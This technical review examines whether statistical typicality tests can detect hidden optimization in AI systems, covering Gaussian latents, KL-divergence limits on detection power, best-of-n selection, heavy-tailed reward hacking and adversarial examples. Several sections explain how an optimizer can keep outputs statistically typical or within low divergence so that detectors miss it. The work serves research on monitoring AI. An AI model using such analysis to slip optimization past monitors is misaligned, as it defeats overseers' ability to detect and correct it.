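# Statistical typicality tests as detectors of hidden optimization in AI systems

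## What statistical typicality is and why optimization might disturb it

A random sample is statistically typical when its measurable features take values that samples from the same source almost always take. If you toss a fair coin a million times, the share of heads will almost certainly be between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, even though you can't predict any single toss. A typicality test computes a statistic of a sample, or of a batch of samples, and flags it when the value is too far from the usual one in either direction.

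Machine-learning researchers developed typicality tests to detect data unlike anything in a model's training set. The tests might also help determine whether a single sample was drawn at random or found by a search, even if the tester did not see any search and does not know what its goal would have been. The sample could be an image, a prompt or a vector of numbers from inside a neural network.

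Optimization pressure is selection, search or training that pushes a sample toward an objective. It is hidden when the tester does not observe the objective or the process. There is decent reason to expect it to leave traces in the sample. A random sample with thousands of coordinates satisfies many statistical regularities at once, and an objective such as "make this classifier answer 'ostrich'" does not reward preserving any of them. A search that improves the objective may therefore break some of them.

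Optimization pressure can act at four points in an AI system. One is the input, where an attacker can search for a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The changed image is called an adversarial example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) recounts an early attempt to detect such images by their likelihood under PixelCNN, a generative model of images. It also recounts the argument that likelihood tests go wrong because they ignore typicality.

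Another is the latent, the vector (usually Gaussian noise) from which a generative model computes a sample. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) uses models that predict video of the results of a robot's actions. It adjusts the starting noise step by step, following the gradient of a score, until the predicted video shows a requested event, such as coffee beans spilling.

Optimization pressure can also show up in a network's activations, the values at a given layer for a given input. Filan (2023) interviewed the researcher Mark Xu about mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to spot unusual events inside a network without knowing in advance what bad behaviour looks like.

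Outputs are the last place, and here the optimizer can be very crude. Anyone who generates many outputs and keeps the best one has optimized the output, even if every candidate was an honest random draw. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) works this out for scientific analyses. Someone runs m independent analyses on data that contain no effect and reports only the largest test statistic, where each statistic follows a standard normal distribution. The typical size of the winner is then about

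√(2 ln m) − (ln ln m + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln m)).

A thousand runs buy about 3.1 standard deviations, and a million runs only about 4.8.

### Entropy and the typical set

If a coin lands heads three times out of four and we toss it 16 times, the single most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 1 percent. Each sequence with 12 heads and 4 tails is 81 times less probable, but there are 1,820 of them, so 12 heads come up about 22 percent of the time. People therefore expect to see one of the many sequences with about 12 heads, not the single most probable sequence.

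Entropy makes this exact by averaging the information content of all outcomes, where the information content of an outcome is its negative log-probability: H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) contrasts this with a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, whose entropy is only 0.08 bits because the result of each toss is nearly certain. The three-in-four coin has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

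The typical set contains the sequences whose information content per toss is close to the entropy. In symbols, a sequence x₁, …, xₙ is typical, within a tolerance ε, if

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ H + ε.

For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, a sequence of 16 tosses with exactly 12 heads meets the typicality condition exactly, because its average surprisal equals the coin's entropy of 0.81 bits per toss. A sequence of all heads averages 0.42 bits per toss, about half the entropy.

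With 16 tosses the distinction is not yet sharp, because the information per toss varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.17 bits. With 1,000 tosses the standard deviation falls to about 0.02 bits. A run of 1,000 heads still has 0.42 bits per toss and is still the most probable single sequence, with a probability near 10⁻¹²⁵. The information per toss converges to the entropy as the number of tosses, n, grows, which is known as the asymptotic equipartition property. It follows from the law of large numbers, because the log-probability of independent tosses is a sum of independent terms. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, state the consequence that matters for testing, which is that for any ε, the typical set holds more than 1 − ε of the probability once n is large enough.

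All sequences of fair coin tosses of a given length have the same probability, so every sequence is typical by this definition, including a thousand heads in a row. *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (2017) concludes that a threshold on likelihood would catch nothing. A tester who counted heads would catch the thousand heads. Likelihood is only one of many possible statistics, and how well a typicality test works depends on which one is chosen.

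### The Gaussian shell

Most latents are vectors of independent standard normal numbers, and for these the typical set has a simple shape. The D coordinates of one vector play the role of the n tosses, and probability density takes the place of probability. With natural logarithms, the information per coordinate of a vector z is

−(1/D) log p(z) = ½ log 2π + ‖z‖² / 2D,

where ‖z‖ is the length of the vector, or its distance from zero. The entropy per coordinate is ½ log 2πe. Subtract one from the other and what remains is ½(‖z‖²/D − 1). So a vector is typical when its mean squared coordinate is close to 1, which puts it at a distance of about √D from the origin.

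Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, starts from a latent of 16,384 numbers. A random latent's distance from the origin is close to the square root of 16,384, which is 128. Seo and colleagues derive that the standard deviation of this distance approaches 1/√2, about 0.71, as the dimension grows. About 99.7 percent of random latents therefore lie between 126 and 130 units from the origin, in a shell that is thin relative to its radius.

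The zero vector has the highest density, about 10³⁵⁵⁸ times that of a point on the shell, but samples practically never land on or near it because there is so little room there. The chance of landing at radius r is the density there times the surface area of a sphere of that radius, which grows as r to the power D − 1. Moving in from radius 128 to 64 multiplies the density by e⁶¹⁴⁴ but divides the area by 2¹⁶³⁸³, so the chance of landing there falls by a factor of about 10²²⁶³.

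Image generators are sensitive to this geometry. In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) changed the length of a Stable Diffusion latent while keeping its direction fixed. The images got worse, both to the eye and by two automatic measures, as the length moved away from 128 in either direction. The likely explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that the network was trained only on noise from the shell.

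The same pattern appears outside machine learning. Vowels recounts how Gilbert Daniels compared 4,063 United States Air Force men on ten body measurements and found none who was close to average on all ten.

Typicality is harder to test when the data isn't Gaussian. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) say they know of concentration results only for log-concave distributions (roughly, those with a single smooth hump) and for stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay stable over time. Photographs fit neither category, and nobody has shown that text or activations fit either one. Testers have to fit a model to ordinary data and trust its likelihoods, or look for a transformation that turns ordinary data into something like Gaussian noise.

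### From a property to a test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a hypothesis test. The tester fixes a reference distribution, the one that samples would follow if nothing unusual had happened. The null hypothesis is that the sample came from this distribution. Their test statistic is the distance between the average negative log-likelihood of a batch and the average over the training data, which stands in for the entropy. They compute this statistic for many batches of ordinary data that the model did not train on, then set the threshold so that 99 percent of these batches pass.

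That choice fixes the false positive rate, the share of ordinary samples or batches that the test flags, at about 1 percent. The test's power is the share of optimized ones that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so researchers often report figures that do not depend on one threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous sample scores higher than a random ordinary one; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to flag 95 percent of the anomalies.

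A high AUROC can make a test look better than it is. If the scores of ordinary and anomalous samples follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 25 percent. If false alarms are limited to 1 percent, the same test catches half of the anomalies.

A typicality test must flag unusually high density as well as unusually low density, because a test that flags only low density rates the zero vector as the least anomalous input possible. The same problem occurs in real models. For one model trained on pictures of clothing, an all-black image had the highest density of any input tried, yet the model never generated one. Wang and colleagues compared one-sided and two-sided likelihood tests using a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When the anomalies were photographs of house numbers, the one-sided test had an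 AUROC of 0.16, far worse than guessing, because the model gave house numbers the higher likelihood. The two-sided test reached 0.69. When the anomalies were celebrity faces, the one-sided test did better, with 0.88 against 0.77. A two-sided test loses some power when the anomalies all lie on the expected side, but a tester who does not know the objective can't know which side that is.

The same blind spot affects the most common way of scoring outliers in several dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a point x lies from the mean μ, counted in standard deviations along each direction of the reference data:

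M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The usual rule flags a point when M(x) exceeds some cut-off, so it can never flag a point for being too close to the mean. Vowels simulated 1,400 points in 20 dimensions and placed 15 of them almost exactly at the mean. A typicality test found all 15. A robust version of the Mahalanobis rule found none.

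The two methods are more alike than this result suggests. For Gaussian data, the log-density is a constant minus half of M², so both methods use the same statistic. They differ only in that the Mahalanobis rule has an upper limit but no lower one. With a lower limit, it would also find the 15 points.

### Does optimization disturb the statistics?

Optimization often disturbs typicality, at least when the optimizer isn't designed to preserve it. *InpaintSLat* (2026) describes a method that fills in missing parts of 3D objects by optimizing the initial latent of a generator. With more optimization steps, the latent drifts away from Gaussian noise and the newly generated region becomes increasingly distorted, even while the preserved region still comes out well.

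The drift can be small, though. In *Noise Matters* (2025), noise optimized to help a diffusion model classify images had a mean of −0.0043, a variance of 1.0282 and a log-density of −23,479. That log-density matches a latent of 16,384 numbers with this variance, which would have a radius of about 129.8, some 2.5 standard deviations beyond the middle of the shell. A two-sided test on the radius would flag it at a false positive rate of 5 percent but narrowly pass it at 1 percent.

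Measuring the radius sometimes misses the disturbance. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) describes optimizing noise to get more varied images from a generator. The optimized noise kept a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a test that measured only the radius would have classified it as typical. But its spectrum had changed. Random noise is white, meaning that it has equal expected power at every spatial frequency, and the optimization had shifted the low frequencies.

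Wang and colleagues give an extreme example, a vector that repeats the two coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2. The mean square of its entries is exactly 1, so with 16,384 entries its radius is exactly 128, which is closer to the typical value than almost any random draw would be. But a test for correlation between entries two places apart immediately detects the repetition.

An optimizer can also be designed to keep the statistics typical. *InpaintSLat* adds a penalty that pulls the latent's mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis back to their Gaussian values. Seo and colleagues penalize departures in the radius, in the correlations between coordinates and in the spectrum. They want plausible video and have no detector to evade, but these are exactly the quantities a tester would think to check.

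### The gap between "atypical" and "optimized"

A typicality test either rejects or fails to reject the hypothesis that a sample came from the reference distribution. This is different from testing whether optimization was involved, which is what the tester wanted to know.

Samples can be atypical even when nobody optimized anything. For example, someone might blend two images by averaging their latents. If the latents are independent and contain 16,384 numbers each, their average has a radius of about 90.5, which is 53 standard deviations inside the shell. Images of house numbers can also be atypical for a model trained on images of animals and vehicles, and any change in what users send can have the same effect.

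A sample can also be optimized and still be typical. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimization in bits, based on how improbable it would be to do equally well without an optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates this as −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good. This measures the result, whereas "optimization pressure" refers to the process. Suppose 30 tosses of a fair coin produce a random-looking string that is exactly what some mind wanted. The outcome carries 30 bits of optimization, but no statistic of the string will reveal them to someone who does not know what the mind wanted. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* explicitly treats the target as an input to the measure. A tester looking for hidden optimization does not have that input and has to hope that the search disturbed something else.

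The number of bits alone does not establish whether an outcome was optimized. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the outcome's probability without an optimizer must be compared with its probability with one. If every optimizer worth considering would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against optimization, even though it had less than one chance in a thousand of arising by luck. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default distribution is the entire problem. A typicality test has the same difficulty, because its reference distribution is such a default.

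*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) considers a researcher who computes two test statistics for the same effect and reports the larger. This is best-of-two optimization, and it distorts the test's error rate. Yet if the true effects across a field are smoothly distributed and nobody knows that distribution, the practice can't be detected from any number of reported statistics. A researcher who instead stops at the first significant result leaves detectable jumps in the distribution of reported statistics at the significance threshold. Detectability therefore depends on the kind of selection and how much the tester knows about the reference distribution, as well as on the amount of selection.

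Nalisnick and colleagues prove a matching limit for their own test. With enough data, it will distinguish another distribution from the model's unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the model's typical set. The test therefore won't detect an optimizer whose outputs stay inside that set.

How often real optimizers stay inside the typical set is mostly an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Theorems bound how much selection a test can miss and how close to ordinary data an adversarial example can lie. Benchmarks of unfamiliar data involve no optimizer, so they can only show that a test detects unfamiliarity. Experiments on image and video generators control the optimization directly, so researchers can trace a flag to its cause. Attacks on classifiers and language models add an opponent who may know the detector. Other experiments examine internal activations,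 or outputs selected or trained for a high score. Live traffic shows how often a test flags ordinary users.

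## Theory: how much optimization a typicality test can detect

Best-of-n selection is the easiest kind of optimization to analyse. Someone draws n independent samples from the reference distribution, scores each of them and keeps the winner. The tester sees only the winner and doesn't know the score. Suppose the test flags ordinary samples at a rate a. The winner is one of the n draws, so the test can flag it only if at least one of those draws fell in the region that the test flags. All n draws miss that region with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. Therefore

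power ≤ 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

The argument does not depend on the score or the test statistic, so the limit holds for every objective and every test of a single sample. With a false positive rate of 1 percent and n = 16, the ceiling on detection power is about 15 percent. Best-of-16 is still a fairly strong optimizer, since its winner averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean if the scores are normally distributed. At the same false positive rate, the ceiling reaches 50 percent at 69 candidates and 95 percent at 299. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it reaches 95 percent only at about 3,000 candidates.

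A test can reach this ceiling, but only by using the hidden score, which the tester does not know. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test flags the samples whose probability the optimizer has raised by the largest factor. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the distribution of the winning sample in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If no two outputs have the same score, output y wins with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that an ordinary sample scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. When every output is very improbable, selection multiplies the probability of y by about n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, which increases with the score. The most powerful test therefore flags the top 1 percent of samples by the hidden score.

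Even a tester with perfect knowledge can sometimes detect very little. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. The model already gives the higher-scoring answer half the time, so selection can at most double its probability, however large n is. A test with a false positive rate of 1 percent therefore has at most 2 percent power.

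### A limit for any optimizer

The counting argument fails when the optimizer does more than pick among ordinary draws. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) start with an image generator's Gaussian noise and change it step by step along the gradient of a reward. They treat the result as a draw from a new distribution, and prove that each sufficiently small step raises the expected reward if the reward varies smoothly with the noise. The optimized noise need not resemble anything the optimizer first drew, so detection depends on how far the new distribution lies from the old one.

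The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the reference distribution and Q the optimized one, then

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized distribution from the original one is the average, over optimized samples, of the logarithm of the factor by which optimization raised their probability. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

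The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on a sample can increase this divergence. A test is such a calculation, and its result is a single yes or no. Under P the answer is yes with probability a, and under Q it is yes with probability equal to the power, b. The divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions, known as the binary relative entropy, therefore cannot exceed the divergence between the full distributions:

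b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ D(Q‖P).

For 95 percent power at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the left side is 4.18. No test can therefore perform that well against an optimizer that stays within about 4.2 nats of the reference distribution, whatever method the optimizer uses. At the same false positive rate, power cannot exceed 36 percent at 1 nat or 8 percent at 0.1 nats.

This limit can be loose for best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had often given as the exact divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. In their two-answer example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n candidates. The following ceilings are for a false positive rate of 1 percent.

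| Candidates (n) | Divergence at most (nats) | Ceiling from counting | Ceiling from divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 55% |
| 69 | 3.25 | 50% | 81% |
| 299 | 4.70 | 95% | 100% |

The divergence limit is higher because it also covers optimizers whose entire divergence comes from moving probability into the flagged region. Best-of-n can't do that, since it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n.

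Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly penalize KL divergence from the original model to try to keep the outputs sensible. This penalty also makes the outputs harder to detect. If it keeps the divergence of a complete answer below 4.2 nats, no test that examines one answer at a time can catch 95 percent of such answers with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, even if the tester has full access to both models.

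### Small amounts of optimization add up

A tester who sees many samples can do better, because a batch of m independent samples has m times the divergence of one. In two-answer selection with a very large n, every answer is the preferred one. A test that flags a batch of seven only if all seven answers are the preferred one has a false positive rate of 1/128, or 0.8 percent, and catches the optimizer practically every time. The divergence bound also requires seven answers, since at 0.69 nats per answer, six fall just short of 4.18 nats and seven exceed it. The tester has to count answers of one kind, because all sequences of seven answers are equally probable under the original model and a test on likelihood would detect nothing.

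Divergence also adds up within a long text, because the divergence between two models' complete outputs is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (a word or part of a word). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this fact. An average of only 0.0042 nats per token adds up to 4.2 nats over a thousand tokens.

It's much harder to find a few optimized samples among many ordinary ones. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) concerns test questions that have leaked into training data, but its bound applies to any batch in which each sample comes from a different distribution with probability α. For m samples,

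power − a ≤ ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1),

where ρ² is the chi-square divergence, the variance under P of the ratio Q(x)/P(x). The proof is short. Mixing shrinks the ratio's deviation from 1 by a factor of α, so the variance shrinks by α², and independence then turns the batch into a product of m equal factors.

For best-of-16 with continuous scores, ρ² is about 7.3. A test with 95 percent power and a 1 percent false positive rate then needs at least 22 outputs if a tenth of them were selected this way, and at least 2,084 if a hundredth were. So when the optimizer acts a tenth as often, the minimum sample is nearly a hundred times as large.

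### The statistic has to register the change

These limits are upper bounds, and a particular test may fall far below them. If the hidden score is independent of the tester's statistic among ordinary samples, then choosing the sample with the best score leaves the statistic's distribution unchanged. The test flags selected samples exactly as often as ordinary ones, so its power equals a for every n.

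This happens easily with Gaussian latents, because the length of a random latent is independent of its direction. If an objective depends only on direction, a test on the radius can't detect selection for it. The test is almost as ineffective when the objective is nearly independent of the radius. Suppose someone draws a million latents of 16,384 numbers and keeps the one with the largest component along a secret direction. That component will be about 4.8, compared with near 0 for an ordinary latent. This adds about 22 to the squared radius, which averages 16,384 and has a standard deviation of 181. A two-sided radius test set to flag 1 percent of ordinary latents would flag about 1.1 percent of latents selected this way. The selection has a divergence of 12.8 nats, three times what reliable detection requires, and a tester who knew the direction would notice the selected latent immediately.

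The vector whose 16,384 entries are all 1 is an even starker case. Its mean squared entry is 1, so its length is exactly 128, and its log-density is exactly minus the entropy of the Gaussian. A derivation by Nalisnick and colleagues implies that it therefore passes the typicality test however small the tolerance. But it is clearly not noise. The average of 16,384 random entries has a standard deviation of 1/128, so this vector's average is 128 standard deviations too high.

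A tester could add the average to the list of statistics. An optimizer could respond with a vector that alternates between 1 and −1, which has an average of 0 but fails a test for correlation between entries, as the repeating vector described earlier does. A vector of 1s and −1s in random order passes both tests, but the fourth powers of its entries average 1, whereas those of Gaussian noise average 3. Each new statistic, including the spectra and block covariances that researchers check in image latents, catches one kind of atypical vector that the earlier tests miss, and the tester has to guess which kinds a search for an unknown objective is likely to produce.

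### When more data does not help

Statisticians call a test consistent against an alternative if its power approaches 100 percent as the batch grows. Nalisnick and colleagues show in their appendix where the typicality test lacks this property. For a large batch, their statistic settles at the gap between two averages: the negative log-likelihood of optimized samples under the reference model, and the entropy of that model. With H for entropy, this gap equals

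|D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)|.

Optimization usually narrows a distribution, so H(Q) is smaller than H(P). If the lost entropy equals the divergence, the two cancel and the statistic goes to zero. Selecting latents by direction alone has this effect, so the average log-density would look right even if a tester collected a billion of them. This is the exception already mentioned, in which the alternative's typical set lies inside the model's. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar case with a model trained on celebrity faces. Pictures of animals and vehicles had an average likelihood closer to the expected value than new pictures of faces did.

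A positive result has the same quantity at its centre. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, prove that for a large enough batch of m samples and a tolerance ε, the test misses an alternative with a probability below

exp(−m(D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P) − 3ε)) + 3ε.

If the divergence clearly exceeds the lost entropy, the optimizer's samples are less probable than usual under the reference model. The typicality test works in this case, and its miss rate falls exponentially as the batch grows, until it reaches a small floor.

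The theorem assumes that the tester knows the reference distribution. This holds for the noise fed to an image generator, whose distribution a programmer chose, but not for photographs or text. Laine and Tomlin tested learned models against a known distribution, a mixture of 20 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. They trained five models of the same form. Each used only about 12 of its 20 clusters, and so spread probability into the empty space between the real ones. Nearly all real samples were typical under the learned models, but only about 40 percent of the learned models' samples were typical under the true distribution.

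An optimizer could hide in the rest of that space. As a remedy, Laine and Tomlin propose training several models and flagging anything that is atypical under at least one of them. This relies on the models making different mistakes. They did in this experiment, where most samples from one learned model were atypical under the others.

### No statistic works against every alternative

The gaps in the typicality test are an instance of a general limit. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any statistic of a single sample, there are alternative distributions against which the test does no better than guessing. The proof assumes only that the statistic discards some information, so that many different samples share the same value. An alternative distribution can then keep the total probability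 of each value but divide it differently among the samples that share that value. The statistic has the same distribution in both cases, so the test flags samples from the original and the alternative equally often.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of independent standard normal numbers. They replace each pair with a pair of equal numbers at the same distance from the origin. This leaves the distribution of the log-density unchanged, so the likelihood test and the typicality test both do no better than chance. The KL divergence is infinite because ordinary pairs are equal with probability zero. A test for equality would catch every altered pair and no ordinary one, but infinite divergence alone does not guarantee that such a test exists. If only one pair in a hundred were altered, the divergence would still be infinite, yet no test of single pairs with a false positive rate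 of 1 percent could flag more than about 2 percent of all pairs.

The theorem shows that undetectable alternatives exist for each statistic. It doesn't show that a search for a real objective would produce one, and a test could still work well against a stated family of optimizers. But the theorem does mean that no test should be called a detector of optimization in general.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether the typical set deserves its special role. Suppose we start with the typical set for the coin that lands heads three times out of four, and swap one of its sequences with 75 percent heads for the all-heads sequence. The new set has the same size and a slightly higher probability, because all heads is the most probable sequence. If the only goal is a small set that holds nearly all the probability, the new set is better.

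This is a fair objection to the claim that typicality defines what is anomalous. It matters less for detecting optimization, where the tester has a reason to flag all heads. Ordinary tossing almost never produces all heads, so flagging it adds almost no false alarms, and someone searching for as many heads as possible would produce it every time. But the tester has to guess that the objective is to get heads, because the definition of the typical set doesn't include an objective.

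Another problem is that probability density depends on how we describe the data. If a change of coordinates stretches a region, the density there falls, although the objects are the same. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, under weak assumptions, an invertible re-encoding can turn any continuous distribution into a uniform one on the unit cube. Every point then has a density of 1, the entropy is 0 and every sample passes the typicality test. For Gaussian latents, replacing each coordinate with its percentile does this. The zero vector, which a radius test flags, becomes the centre of the cube and has the same density as every other point.

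They prove two stronger versions for distributions whose density is positive everywhere on a convex region. First, one can choose an encoding that gives each point almost any density, provided the chosen values vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. Second, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting data to Gaussian noise before testing therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, because many conversions produce perfect Gaussian noise, and which points count as typical depends on the conversion used.

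Zhang and colleagues reply that no re-encoding can give positive density to something that could never occur. They think a house number could never come from a distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, so in their view the models are wrong about such images. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs makes every image possible, though extremely improbable. The dispute doesn't apply to latents, because a Gaussian gives every vector a positive density.

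Detection is still possible despite both results. KL divergence is the same in every encoding, so the upper limits on a test's power do not depend on the encoding. Ratios of two densities are also unaffected, because the stretching factors cancel, and Le Lan and Dinh recommend them for this reason. But a ratio requires a second distribution, which amounts to an explicit guess about what the anomalies look like. A tester can also have good reason to prefer one encoding. For example, an image generator learned to process noise in particular coordinates, so departures from Gaussian noise in those coordinates can affect the images.

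### Large gains at almost no divergence

How much an optimizer can gain while staying close to the reference distribution depends on how often samples from that distribution have extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues call a score heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if the score has heavy tails and a finite mean, there are distributions with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

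The construction shifts a small amount of probability to very high scores. Suppose that an ordinary sample exceeds a score x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, so that the average is 1.5. An optimizer raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, leaving the relative odds unchanged among scores above 1,000 and among those below. The average score rises by about 15, and the divergence from the ordinary distribution is 0.15 nats. If the optimizer instead makes scores above a million occur once in 100,000 samples, the average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Making those scores ten times as frequent raises the gain to about 150, with a divergence of only 0.003 nats.

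A test of single samples has almost no chance of detecting the optimizer here. When one output in 100,000 comes from the optimizer's manipulation, a test with a false positive rate of 1 percent flags at most 1.001 percent of all outputs. The divergence is small because manipulated outputs are rare. Each one could still be glaringly atypical if the tester measured the right property, since the reference distribution would produce such outputs only once in 10¹⁸ draws.

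Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on divergence does limit the gain when the score has light tails, meaning that extreme scores become rare at least exponentially fast. They also prove that the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. If the score follows a bell curve, raising its average by δ standard deviations requires a divergence of at least δ²/2 nats. An optimizer could therefore gain about 2.9 standard deviations with the 4.2 nats that reliable detection requires, but only 0.2 if it were limited to 0.02 nats.

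To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores of random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-reward token sequences. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Inserting it into 1 percent of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

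That evidence is encouraging for these two models, but sampling can't rule out rare extremes, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light tails also don't guarantee good answers, because a reward model's errors can depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence may explain the over-optimization that other researchers have measured.

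## Theory: adversarial examples that lie close to ordinary data

An attacker who alters an image to fool a classifier usually has to make the altered image look unchanged to a person. Researchers represent this limit with a perturbation budget ε, the greatest distance the attacker may move an input. If a classifier labels an input x correctly, an adversarial example for x is an input within distance ε of x that has the same true label but that the classifier labels wrongly.

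Distance can mean ordinary Euclidean distance or the largest change to any single coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. A common limit for these images is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

### Why errors can be close to almost everything

Typicality tests work because of concentration of measure, the tendency of smooth functions of many independent variables to be almost constant. The radius of a Gaussian latent is one such function. Another is the distance from a random input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, so this distance is nearly the same for almost all inputs. It is zero for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. If those are not too rare, the usual distance must be small, so concentration of measure also helps an attacker by placing misclassified inputs close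 to almost all ordinary ones.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, makes this exact. Suppose that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and that we measure Euclidean distance. Let E be the error region, μ(E) its probability, and E_ε the set of all points within ε of it. Then, as Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) state it in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*,

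μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The bound holds for an error region of any shape. The region that is hardest to reach is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

If a classifier errs on one input in a million, Φ⁻¹ of its error rate is −4.75. Allowing perturbations of up to 7 units raises this to 2.25, and Φ(2.25) is 98.8 percent, so almost every input is within 7 units of an error. Two random inputs in 3,072 dimensions are about 78 units apart, so an attacker usually needs to move an input less than a tenth of that distance.

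Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on data they could describe exactly. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then searched for errors by following the gradient of the network's loss and moving back onto the sphere after every step. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

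These adversarial examples have exactly the right radius and the same probability density as every other point on the sphere, so neither a radius test nor a likelihood test can detect them. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for this dataset, no feature can identify an adversarial example as tampered with, because most ordinary errors also lie close to a correctly classified point.

That claim is too strong if it means no test could exist. If an attacker's inputs always fall in a region that has a probability of one in a million under ordinary data, their distribution diverges from that of ordinary data by at least 13.8 nats, far more than reliable detection requires. A test that flagged exactly the classifier's errors would catch every successful attack and raise a false alarm on one in a million ordinary inputs. But the tester would have to know where the classifier is wrong, and someone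 who knew that could fix the classifier instead.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that any classifier with a constant error rate is vulnerable if its inputs come from a concentrated space, which includes more than spheres and Gaussians. For example, if an input consists of n independent parts, the attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them. These proofs show that errors exist nearby, but not that an attacker can find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks that find them when the input's parts are independent.

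### Measuring concentration in real images

Pixels are not independent, and the theorems weaken quickly when data occupy only a small part of the space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a bound for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of all possible images, a random image of that class is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

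1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images. A budget of ε = 1 is then enough for 99.97 percent of images. But if the class fills only half the range of each of 3,072 coordinates, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4, which is more than the typical distance of about 11 between two random images from the class.

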